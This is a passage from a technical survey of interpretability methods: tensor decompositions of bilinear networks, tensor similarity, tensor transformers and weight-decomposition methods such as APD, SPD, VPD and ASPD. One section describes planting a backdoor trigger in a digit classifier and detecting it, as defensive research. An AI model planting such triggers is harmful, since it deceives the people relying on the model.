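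A small example shows why the analysis has to look beyond one layer. Suppose the first layer computes $h_1 = 10x_1^2$ and $h_2 = 0.1x_2^2$, and the second computes $y = 100h_2^2$. Judged by the first layer alone, $h_1$ looks 100 times as important as $h_2$. But the second layer doesn't use $h_1$, and the whole network computes $x_2^4$.

Orthogonalisation starts at the input and moves up one layer at a time. It flattens each layer's tensor into a matrix, with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, and factors this matrix as $RQ$, where the rows of $Q$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. $Q$ replaces the layer's matrix, and $R$ moves into both inputs of the next layer. In the example, the first layer becomes $h_1 = x_1^2$ and $h_2 = x_2^2$. The factor of 0.1 moves into the second layer twice, once through each input, which turns that layer into $y = h_2^2$. The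 network still computes $x_2^4$, but the first layer no longer contains misleading scales.

Diagonalisation then moves down from the output. For each bond, it multiplies everything above the bond by its own transpose, which gives a square matrix $G$ called the Gram matrix. For a direction $u$ of length 1 at that bond, $u^T G u$ is the total squared size of the part of the full tensor that passes through $u$. (This works because the first step made the layers below neutral.) The eigenvectors of $G$ with the largest eigenvalues are therefore the most important directions. In the example,

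$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

so $h_2$ carries everything and $h_1$ nothing. Because all copies of a layer are the same, the algorithm needs only one Gram matrix per layer, and it can compute each from the one above.

Truncation keeps the top directions at each bond and deletes the rest. In the example, it deletes $h_1$ without changing the output. In a real network it usually causes some error, and Dooms and colleagues prove a limit on that error. The relative error of the full tensor stays below $\epsilon$ if truncation reduces the squared size of each Gram matrix by no more than a fraction $\epsilon^2 / (2^{L+1} - 1)$. The denominator is the number of bonds in the unfolded tree, which is 15 for three layers. They leave a limit on the network's loss to future work.

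The running time grows with $L h^4$, where $L is the number of layers and $h$ is the width, so it rises only linearly as layers are added. Memory is the tighter constraint, because the algorithm has to hold $h^3$ numbers, which is about 453 million at width 768 but nearly 2 trillion at width 12,288.

### A three-layer network for house numbers

Dooms and colleagues tried this on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits cropped from street-view photographs. Their main model has three bilinear layers of width 256 and classifies about 85% of the test images correctly. They could remove about 70% of the directions at its bonds without losing accuracy, and about 90% with only a small drop.

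They also compared ODT with singular value decomposition (SVD) applied to each layer separately. Their measure was the effective dimension of each bond, which counts directions according to their size, so that many tiny ones add little:

| Bond | SVD of each layer | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| First (nearest the input) | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Second | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Third | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Fourth | 229.2 | 5.7 |

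The network looks simple only when its layers are taken together, which is a strong argument for analysing them that way. The lowest figures need some care, however, because the constant dominates the first two bonds. Without it, the effective dimension is about 14 at every bond. Full accuracy also takes more than 14 directions, since removing 70% of the 256 still leaves about 77. Directions that contribute little to the size of the tensor evidently still matter for some images.

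Interactions with the constant make up about 90% of the size of the first two layers. Multiplying an input by 1 leaves it unchanged, so these layers mostly add up patterns from the image, and most of the multiplication between inputs happens in the third. The researchers therefore treated the first two layers as linear and traced the third layer's top eigenvector for each digit back to the pixels. The resulting images look like typical digits. Negative eigenvectors usually show a stroke that would turn the digit into another one, such as a line that closes the top of a 5 and makes it look like a 9.

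This is encouraging, but it is a weak test of depth because a chi-net with one bilinear layer already gets 83.8% on this task, compared with 85.4% for three. Dooms and colleagues expect the layers of deeper models to interact in complex ways that are harder to interpret.

Even here, an individual prediction can depend on many small features. In one example, the network correctly labels a 3 that looks rather like a 9. The strongest positive feature is one for 9, but the network still outputs 3, by a narrow margin, because a long tail of small negative features lowers the score for 9. Keeping only the top few features would have given the wrong digit.

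The abstract claims that chi-nets have the same accuracy as ordinary networks, but the paper's own results show a consistent gap:

| Layers | Chi-net | ReLU network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 points |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 points |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 points |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 points |

The appendix claims only near parity. It also notes that ReLU networks benefit from more passes through the same data, while chi-nets sometimes don't, so the gap may persist when data is scarce.

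### Comparing two networks by their tensors

A single tensor for the whole network also lets us check whether two networks compute the same thing. The usual methods compare either outputs or weights. Comparing outputs only covers the inputs tested, and comparing weights can show a large difference between networks that differ only in the order of their neurons.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a measure called tensor similarity. It is the cosine similarity between the full tensors of two networks, adjusted so that it ignores differences that don't affect the function. In the version they recommend, the similarity of networks $A$ and $B$ is

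$$\mathrm{sim}(A, B) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A(x) \cdot B(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\lVert A(x) \rVert^2]\; \mathbb{E}[\lVert B(x) \rVert^2]}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random inputs whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. Nobody has to generate these inputs. The average of a product of normal variables has an exact formula, so one can calculate the score from the weights.

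For example, the average of $x_1^2 x_2^2$ is 1 and the average of $x_1^4$ is 3, so a network that computes $x_1^2$ and another that computes $x_2^2$ have a similarity of 1/3. Their similarity is above zero, even though they use different inputs, because both outputs are never negative. The similarity of $x_1^2$ and $x_1 x_2$ is zero.

A change of basis does not affect the score, because the score depends only on the full tensor. If we rotate the directions at a bond and apply the inverse rotation in the next layer, the two cancel when we combine the layers. Reordering the hidden neurons also leaves the tensor unchanged. Multiplying the whole output by a positive number changes the tensor but not the score, because cosine similarity does not depend on length.

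To compare deep networks without building their tensors, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues work up through both networks at once. Using the same letters as for a single layer, where $W$ and $V$ multiply the input and $P$ projects the product down, each step computes

$$G' = P_A \left[ (W_A G W_B^T) \odot (V_A G V_B^T) + (W_A G V_B^T) \odot (V_A G W_B^T) \right] P_B^T$$

The matrix $G$ contains the overlaps between the two networks' directions at one bond, and $G'$ contains those at the next. At the input, $G$ is the identity matrix. At the output, the sum of its diagonal entries is the overlap between the full tensors. The brackets include a second term because swapping $W$ and $V$ doesn't change what a layer computes.

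### Where the guarantee weakens

For a single layer, the score is 1 if and only if the two functions are the same up to a positive factor. In deeper networks, functions that are the same up to a positive factor can still score below 1. A full comparison would have to average over every possible order of the tensor's inputs, which would destroy the tree structure that keeps the calculation feasible, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues average only within each layer.

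With averaging only within layers, two deep networks can compute the same function and have tensors with zero overlap. For example, suppose one network computes $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another computes $x_1 x_2$ first and then squares it. Both produce $x_1^2 x_2^2$. The first network's tensor has nonzero entries only where the inputs are in the order 1, 1, 2, 2 or 2, 2, 1, 1. In the second network's tensor, the first two inputs must be one 1 and one 2, and so must the last two, so its nonzero entries are all in different places. A score of 1 still proves that two deep networks match, but a low score doesn't prove that they differ. The abstract's claim that the method turns checking for equivalence into "a solved algebraic problem" is therefore too strong for deep networks.

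The Gaussian assumption is another limitation. The score doesn't depend on a dataset, but it does depend on the assumption that every input is equally variable and independent of the others, which is far from true of pixels and word embeddings. Suppose network $A$ adds up the squares of 100 inputs, and network $B$ computes the same sum plus $10x_1x_2$. Their similarity is 0.995, because the extra term is small on typical Gaussian inputs. But if the first two inputs are 3 and the rest are 0, $A$ gives 18 and $B$ gives 108. If real data often looks like this, a score of 0.995 would be very misleading.

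### What tensor similarity detected

The paper's most practical experiment involves a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when an input contains a particular trigger. The researchers trained a network with one bilinear layer on the house numbers. They then continued training it after adding a small black diamond to the corner of 10% of the images and relabelling those images as 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on normal test images stayed at 81%.

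They saved copies of the network before and after the attack, and took the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them. A larger gap means that the measure separates the groups more clearly:

| What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Full tensors | 0.24 |
| The part of the tensor that produces the score for 9 | 0.43 |
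| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity gives a clearer signal than any other method that doesn't require knowing the trigger, and it also points to the right digit. But it needs a clean copy of the network for comparison, and a change in the score for 9 alone doesn't show that there is a backdoor, because ordinary training on more 9s would also change it.

In another experiment that confirms this, the researchers trained a network on the digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, then removed 9 from the training data and later put it back. The part of the tensor for 9 was similar across all the stages without 9, and nearly perpendicular to that part in the stages with 9. The same change was visible in the overall tensor, and was clearer there than in comparisons of outputs or raw weights.

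They also examined grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later generalises. A single bilinear layer learned to add numbers modulo 113. Its accuracy on unseen sums jumped from chance to perfect, but tensor similarity showed that the network kept reorganising afterwards. Its function settled near the end of training, by which time the loss had also reached its lowest level.

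Only the last experiment used more than one layer. It compared 101 copies of a language model saved during training. The model had 2.9 million parameters and two attention layers, with no MLPs. Tensor similarity divided the whole of training into distinct periods, whereas the other measures mainly separated the earliest copies from the rest. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better evidence that the method detects changes than that it finds the parts responsible.

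### Replacing softmax in attention

Ordinary attention doesn't fit into a tensor, because it passes its scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1. This involves exponentials and a division. Bilinear attention instead computes two sets of scores and multiplies them:

$$s_{ij} = (q_i \cdot k_j)(q'_i \cdot k'_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} s_{ij}\, v_j$$

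Here $i$ is the current token, $j$ runs over that token and the earlier ones, and the queries $q$, keys $k$ and values $v$ are linear maps of the tokens' vectors. Each term in the sum multiplies two queries, two keys and a value, so the layer is a polynomial of degree 5. Two such layers in a row form a polynomial of degree 25. A transformer with bilinear attention and bilinear MLPs is often called a tensor transformer.

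Without softmax, the model can add up the products of keys and values before applying the queries. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Logan Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, calculates that this takes less computation once the text has more tokens than the square of the head's dimension. For a dimension of 128, that is about 16,000 tokens, though the post gives 1,600 at one point, which seems to be a slip. But bilinear attention can't produce as wide a range of attention patterns as softmax can.

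### The cost of training tensor transformers

To test how well such models perform, Riggs, also a senior author of the tensor similarity paper, trained four language models with about 500 million parameters each, combining SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with softmax or bilinear attention. He measured how much training each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of MLP made almost no difference. Bilinear attention required slightly more training, and the full tensor version, with both bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention, needed about 4% more data.

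Riggs lists several reasons to treat this figure cautiously. The models with bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters. Softmax attention also ran much faster because its code is highly optimised, so he compared the models as if each training step took the same time. In earlier runs at roughly the size of GPT-2 Small, the tensor versions did much worse. He suspects this was because the training code he borrowed suited softmax models of exactly that size, and doesn't conclude that the tensor versions improve with scale. Overall, he estimates that the attention variant is anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better than softmax, and he has not measured how the gap changes with scale.

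Normalisation is a further complication. Without constants, doubling the input of a bilinear layer makes its output 4 times as large, and after three layers the factor is 256. Training would soon become unstable, so most models rescale their activations for each input, which a polynomial can't do exactly. The chi-net instead divides by an average over many inputs, which then becomes part of the weights. The small language model in the tensor similarity experiments has only one rescaling step, just before the output. Riggs says that RMSNorm, the usual method, can also be treated as a tensor network, but he concedes that he also normalised the queries and keys, which puts a small part of his models outside the framework. So the 4% figure comes from models that don't quite match the theory.

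Riggs claims as an advantage of tensor networks that their circuits stay the same when the input is scaled, because every part of the output changes in proportion. This is true of a bilinear layer without constants, but may not be true of a layer with one. For example, a layer that uses a constant to compute $x_1 + x_1 x_2$ gives 1 + 1 on the input (1, 1) and 2 + 4 on the input (2, 2), so the second term's share rises from a half to two-thirds. The proportions would shift in the same way in the house-number model, where interactions with the constant dominated the first two layers.

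### Exact but hard to read

In September 2026, Riggs wrote that he still couldn't interpret a tensor transformer even as small as GPT-2 Small. He was trying to reverse-engineer one language task and some toy algorithmic tasks, and found it very hard despite the architecture's mathematical advantages. This is one researcher's informal report, but he helped develop these tools and has good reason to want them to work.

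The size of the polynomial is one obstacle. Three layers of width 768 have about 3 × 10¹⁸ different products for each output, even after we merge products that differ only in order. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, apparently tried to interpret ordinary networks by splitting them into terms of different degrees, and found that the number of terms grew exponentially. Riggs expects this approach to fail on tensor transformers for the same reason.

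The tensor reproduces the network exactly. Computing it requires only the weights and always gives the same result. But the tensor is one enormous part, and it explains little until someone finds a good way to divide it.

ODT divides the network into ranked directions at each bond. These directions have to be perpendicular, so they can't separate features in superposition, just as a single layer's eigenvectors can't. ODT also doesn't identify which directions in different layers belong to the same mechanism. Truncation can show that a network needs only 77 directions at a bond, but researchers still have to work out what those directions do together.

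Riggs nevertheless argues that tensor transformers are a good place to test ideas about interpretability, because ReLU and softmax can't be the reason a method fails there. One proposal is to start with languages simple enough that the right answer is known. *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages* describes a small example in which "alice" is followed by "sees" 70% of the time, and certain pairs of words, such as "beach" and later "big", make a particular next word likely. The word-to-word frequencies are visible directly in the weights. Two of the four rules about pairs are also visible, as positive entries in the matrix that determines the attention scores. The other two appear there as negative entries, but a second negative number in the value and output matrices makes their effect positive, so someone who read only the attention scores would wrongly conclude that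 the model suppresses the words it predicts.

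## Splitting the weights into components

Tensor methods work only on networks built or retrained without ReLU and softmax. Most networks people want to explain already exist in their ordinary form, so researchers have also looked for ways to split up the weights without changing the architecture.

### The limit of singular value decomposition

The standard way to split a matrix is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes it as a sum:

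$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each term in the singular value decomposition (SVD) of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix that reads the input along one direction, $v_i$, and writes the result along another, $u_i$, scaled by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The $v_i$ are perpendicular to each other, and so are the $u_i$. *Beyond Components* (2025) applies SVD inside single attention heads and MLP layers, and reports that one head can perform several overlapping functions along different singular directions.

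Like eigenvectors, these directions can't separate features in superposition. In the triangle example, the layer's matrix has the three feature directions as its columns:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac{1}{2} & -\tfrac{1}{2} \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

SVD splits a 2-by-3 matrix into at most two parts, so it can't give each of the three features its own part. The two singular values here are also equal, at about 1.22, so any two perpendicular write directions give a valid SVD, as with tied eigenvalues in a bilinear layer. If we choose the axes as the write directions, each part is one row of the matrix. The first row responds to all three features, and the second responds to features 2 and 3.

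We get a better result by splitting the matrix into columns:

$$W = w_1 e_1^{T} + w_2 e_2^{T} + w_3 e_3^{T}$$

where $e_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and so on. Each of these rank-one pieces reads one feature and writes that feature's direction. When only feature 2 is present, we need just one piece, whereas SVD needs both of its parts.

We can read the pieces from the columns of $W$ only because each input coordinate is a single feature. If we rotated the three-dimensional input space, the columns would change, and we couldn't tell from the matrix entries alone which three directions correspond to features. We would have to look at the inputs that actually occur and search for pieces that add up to $W$, with only a few needed for each input.

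### Components as large as the network

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues turned this search into a training procedure called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and look for vectors that add up to it. Each of these vectors, called a parameter component, is a candidate for one mechanism. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons across several layers, and a single component could contain all the weights involved. Deleting that component should change the outputs that depend on that fact and leave the others unchanged.

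For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It adds up the $k$ components with the largest estimated contributions, runs the network with only those weights, and adjusts the components to bring the output closer to the original network's. A second loss trains all the components to add up to the network's weights. A third penalises the singular values of each component's matrices to keep the component simple, favouring those that use few directions and few layers.

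Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. In a network that stored five features in two dimensions, APD found one component for each feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11% too short. In another network, 50 neurons computed $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for 100 separate inputs, so some neurons had to help compute more than one function. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. Braun and colleagues could delete half of the components with little effect on the output, as long as they kept those for the active inputs. Some components also contained part of a second function, more often when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

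These are good results for a first attempt, because SVD could not have found 100 parts in a layer of 50 neurons. But APD was impractical for much larger networks, because every component takes up as much memory as the whole network and the researcher has to guess $k$ in advance.

The gradients are also an unreliable measure of importance. Suppose a component contributes 10 to a score, and the network caps the score at 5. A small change to the component has no effect, so its gradient is zero and APD would rate it as unimportant, even though deleting it would reduce the score from 5 to 0.

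### Random ablation of rank-one pieces

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed all three problems. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A subcomponent of a 768-by-3,072 matrix takes only 3,840 numbers to store. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, so SPD can still find features in superposition. A mechanism that spans several matrices consists of several subcomponents, which researchers have to group afterwards.

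SPD also replaces gradients and the fixed $k$ with ablations. For each input, it assigns every subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 has to stay as it is, while one with importance 0 should be removable, partly or completely, without changing the output. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, runs the network, and penalises any change in the output. A separate penalty pushes the importances towards zero, so a subcomponent keeps a high importance only if ablating it changes the output.

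Measuring the importances directly would take far too many runs, so SPD trains a very small network for each subcomponent to predict its importance. Each network uses only $v \cdot x$, the dot product of the subcomponent's own vector $v$ and the input $x$.

SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks without making the components too short. It also worked on two harder networks that APD could not handle. Another study later applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 Small, but decomposing a whole language model required further changes.

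### The adversarial version, step by step

Random ablations are too weak a test of a decomposition. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues report that a decomposition can do well on random ablations even though other ablations make the output worse than random guessing. They also found subcomponents that combined two unrelated computations, one for inputs with a positive reading and one for inputs with a negative reading. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for the most damaging ablations during training and adds a penalty to separate such combinations. The paper is dated April 2026, and they posted it to arXiv in October.

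VPD begins by writing each weight matrix as a sum of $C$ subcomponents and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^{T} + \Delta$$

The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the subcomponents and $\Delta$ add up to exactly the original weights from the start. The causal importance of $\Delta$ is always zero, which means the network should work equally well without it.

A single transformer then predicts the causal importance $g_c$ of every subcomponent at every token position. Its input is all the activations that enter the network's weight matrices. Unlike the language model, it can also use later tokens. This is reasonable because a value computed at one position may matter only for a later prediction. Going by its listed dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model that VPD was used on. Researchers need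 it to know which subcomponents matter on a new input, though it isn't part of the explanation.

The importances set limits on how far VPD may ablate each subcomponent. Its mask, the number that multiplies it, is

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

If $g_c = 1$, the mask is always 1. If $g_c = 0.2$, the mask can be anything from 0.2 to 1, and $r_c = 0.5$ gives 0.6. VPD replaces the original matrix with the masked sum and compares the network's predictions with the original ones using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

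In the three-feature example, an input that contains only feature 1 needs importances of (1, 0, 0). The second and third pieces read zero on this input, so their masks make no difference. If we had split the matrix into its two rows instead, an input with feature 2 would need both rows at full strength.

VPD chooses the values $r_c$ in two ways. For stochastic masks, it draws them at random and applies them to a random selection of the weight matrices. For adversarial masks, it repeatedly adjusts the values to increase the divergence, keeping them between 0 and 1. Restarting this process for every batch of text would take a lot of compute, so during training VPD carries the values over from one batch to the next and updates them three times per training step.

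An unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test. Suppose 100 unused pieces each have a tiny effect on a score, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. Together the effects cancel, but if the adversary deletes only the negative pieces, the score rises by 0.5. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a finished decomposition, they make the adversary use the same ablation values for every text in the batch, to exclude ablations tailored to chance effects on a single input.

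Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Divergence under adversarial masks | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Divergence under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Importances above zero | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many inputs | 0.0001 |
| Remainder size | The squared entries of $\Delta$ | 10,000,000 |

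The last weight is so large because the squared entries are tiny, with an average of about 0.0000024 at the end of training.

The importance loss adds up $g_c^{\,p}$ over all subcomponents and averages the result over token positions. Training starts at $p = 2$, which is easier to optimise, and gradually lowers $p$ to 0.4. At $p = 0.4$, an importance of 0.01 still adds about 0.16 to the sum, so reducing small importances all the way to zero lowers the loss noticeably.

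This loss alone gives no reason to separate two mechanisms that happen to fit into one subcomponent. If one mechanism matters at 500 positions in a batch and the other at 500 different ones, the cost is the same whether they are together or apart. The frequency loss breaks the tie. If $s_c$ is the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ over the batch, each subcomponent contributes an amount proportional to

$$s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$$

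For the combined subcomponent, $s_c = 1{,}000$ and this is about 9,967. For two separate subcomponents, each with $s_c = 500$, the total is about 8,969, so splitting gives a lower value. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no reason to think that rank and frequency are the best measures of simplicity, and that nobody has a principled general measure.

### A language model in 9,972 pieces

The researchers trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text, and decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, which contain more than half of the parameters.

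VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end, 9,972 were alive, meaning that their average importance was above one millionth. At each token position, an average of 205 had an importance above zero, about 2% of those alive.

| Layer | Alive | Used per position |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |

SVD would split the same 24 matrices into 18,432 parts. VPD can find more parts than SVD, but it needed fewer for the model as a whole.

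To check how much of the model's behaviour the pieces preserve, the researchers measured cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. They also looked up how much of its original training the model had needed to reach the same score. All of these versions omit the remainder:

| Version | Cross-entropy | Share of training needed |
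|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With 205 subcomponents per position, the model performs only as well as it did after 12% of its training, even though the differences in cross-entropy look small. The improvements from later training evidently depend on many small contributions that these subcomponents leave out. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their figures with those for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on one layer of GPT-4, which reached 10%. The comparison is only rough because the two models are so different.

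They could easily have achieved a nearly perfect score with only the important subcomponents by training on that score directly, but chose not to because this would not have shown that the subcomponents match the model's own computation. Their figures are therefore more trustworthy than a similar score from a method that optimised for it.

The adversarial test gives more cause for concern. The table shows the divergence from the original model as the adversary takes more steps to find damaging masks:

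| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. By 160 steps, the ablated model is therefore confidently wrong, even though the adversary has only changed subcomponents that VPD scored as unimportant or partly unimportant. Some of this may come from harmless interference adding up, and the researchers don't want complete robustness. But they say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and suspect that much better results are possible. For now, a subcomponent with low causal importance is safe to remove in most combinations, but not all.

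### Editing the weights by hand

One promised advantage of decomposing weights is that researchers can directly edit a part they understand. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons such as ":)" and ":-(". They wanted to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o", without changing anything else. A simple rule about colons would not work, because most colons in ordinary text don't begin an emoticon.

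They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They picked one and changed only its write direction:

$$u_{\text{new}} = -\alpha\, \frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert}$$

where $u_o$ is the direction that makes the token "o" more likely and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent has a negative reading on emoticons. With a reading of −4 and $\alpha = 3$, the edited piece adds 12 units along the "o" direction.

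The manual edit made the model much more likely to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small low-rank correction to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on ten examples caused less unwanted change than the manual edit in the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon, but more in the rest of the dataset. One trained on 947 examples caused less in both places.

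So ordinary training is still the better tool when there are enough examples, but the researchers used the subcomponent to find the training examples for LoRA, so the decomposition helped both methods. They say they cherry-picked the task because it involved so few subcomponents, and that the manual edit was the first they tried. The edit shows that reading a subcomponent as "detect this, write that" can be accurate enough to act on, at least in an easy case.

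### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) takes another approach to finding parts of a network that are active on only some inputs. Its method, L3D, decomposes gradients. If moving the weights in some direction would not affect the output on a given input, the gradient along that direction is zero. The gradients for many inputs should therefore show which weights work together.

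For each input, L3D picks another input at random and uses the network's output on it as a reference. It then computes how a small change to each weight would move the first output towards or away from the reference. Suppose a network computes $y_1 = a x_1$ and $y_2 = b x_2$, with both weights equal to 1. On the input (2, 0) with the reference output (0, 3), the squared distance is

$$(2a - 0)^2 + (0b - 3)^2$$

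Its gradient with respect to $(a, b)$ is (8, 0), because changing $b$ does nothing when $x_2$ is zero. If the input is (0, 3) and the reference is (2, 0) instead, the gradient is (0, 18), so the two gradients separate the two mechanisms.

In a larger network, L3D compresses these gradients much as a TopK autoencoder compresses activations. Each decoder direction is a low-rank set of weights, which the researchers call a subnetwork.

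On a toy network with five features in two dimensions, L3D found five subnetworks, each almost perfectly aligned with one feature. The reconstructed gradients had an error of 19%, which the researchers attribute to interference between features. Changing the weights along one subnetwork changed the output mainly on inputs that contained the matching feature, and a large enough change switched that feature off. The researchers also report nearly perfect recovery in other toy networks, including some where several circuits share the same weights, and preliminary results on a real transformer and an image network.

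L3D doesn't require the subnetworks to add up to the original weights. It can find the directions in which a change would matter, but doesn't determine how much of the existing weights belongs to each mechanism. It also relies on gradients, so it would miss the component in the example with the capped score. Chrisman and colleagues argue that such local estimates usually work well in current models. Two months later, two of the three L3D researchers stopped using gradient attributions in SPD, partly because such attributions are often poor approximations.

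### Tying weight components to activation features

The most recent method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), returns to activations, using features in them to choose between the many ways of splitting a matrix. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai introduced it in *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026).

ASPD trains a sparse encoder on the residual stream, as in an ordinary autoencoder. Each latent has a direction for reconstructing the stream and also controls one rank-one weight component, $u_c v_c^T$. When the latent is active, the component is switched on, and otherwise it is off. If $x$ is the input to the weight matrix, the components that are on have to reproduce the matrix's output:

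$$Wx \approx \sum_{c\ \text{on}} u_c\, (v_c \cdot x)$$

A label for the latent therefore also describes when the weight component operates. Training compares the two sides at the matrix, whereas VPD compares predictions at the end of the network. Comparing at the matrix gives a more direct training signal in a deep model, because the signal doesn't have to pass back through dozens of later layers.

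Cao and colleagues tested the method on one weight matrix in each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 Small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma 2 2B, and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. In the main readability test, a language model was given four examples that activated a component and one that belonged to a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

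| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with a local loss added | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The second row treats a transcoder as a special case of ASPD, in which the encoder's direction also serves as the component's read direction.

The researchers also tested whether they could edit one feature without disturbing others. They trained a separate autoencoder on the matrix's output, deleted the weight components that most affected one of its latents, and divided the change in that latent by the change in the rest. In Qwen, ASPD's ratio was 6.7 times the ratio from deleting the same number of components at random. The transcoder's was 2.5 times the random ratio, and VPD's was 0.9 times. When the researchers targeted several latents at once, ASPD's result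 rose to 11.1 times.

The ratios make the difference between ASPD and the transcoder look larger than it is. Before dividing by the random baseline, the scores for a single latent in Qwen were 0.053 for ASPD and 0.050 for the transcoder, a difference well within the margin of error. ASPD has the higher ratio because its random deletions score lower than the transcoder's. A score of 0.053 means the measured change in the target was only about a twentieth of the change elsewhere.

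The results for VPD are hard to interpret. All the methods in this comparison trained on 2 billion tokens, while the original VPD run used about 13 billion. VPD also needs careful tuning for each new model, so scores near chance could mean that training failed. Cao and colleagues tried counting only the higher causal importances, which had made VPD's subcomponents easier to interpret in the original work, but scores on the two larger models stayed near chance. At the least, VPD is not yet easy to apply to models of this size.

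ASPD drops some of the requirements that made VPD's components candidates for mechanisms. Its components don't have to add up to the original matrix, and it doesn't use an adversary to test whether inactive components can be partly switched on. Cao and colleagues tried adding such requirements and found mixed or negative effects on their scores. But those scores measure whether components are readable and easy to edit, and a component could score well on both without being part of how the network computes. For example, if $W$ were the identity matrix, which copies its input, ASPD could still find thousands of readable components, one for each feature in the activations, even though the matrix treats all the features the same way.

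In a more detailed test, the researchers decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 components. They looked for a circuit that earlier work had mapped, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One attention head in this circuit finds the repeated name and steers later heads away from it. They found a query component and a key component that contribute strongly to this behavior, and deleting both from the weights largely suppressed the head's attention pattern. In another head, the closest component they found responds to any token that follows a name, but the circuit needs the token that follows "John" specifically.

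## Why a distributed set of components is hard to define

The circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John includes many attention heads in several layers. No single head or weight component explains why the model answers "Mary", so we have to explain a set of parts, and we need a rule for which parts belong to it.

Removing a part to see whether the output changes works as a test when the parts act independently, as in the toy matrix with a doubling piece and a tripling piece. In a trained network the parts interact, so the effect of removing one depends on which others are missing.

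### Parts that cancel

Suppose a network's output is $3 + a - b$, where part A supplies $a$ and part B supplies $b$. On some input, $a$ and $b$ both equal 2.

| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 5 |
| A and B | 3 |

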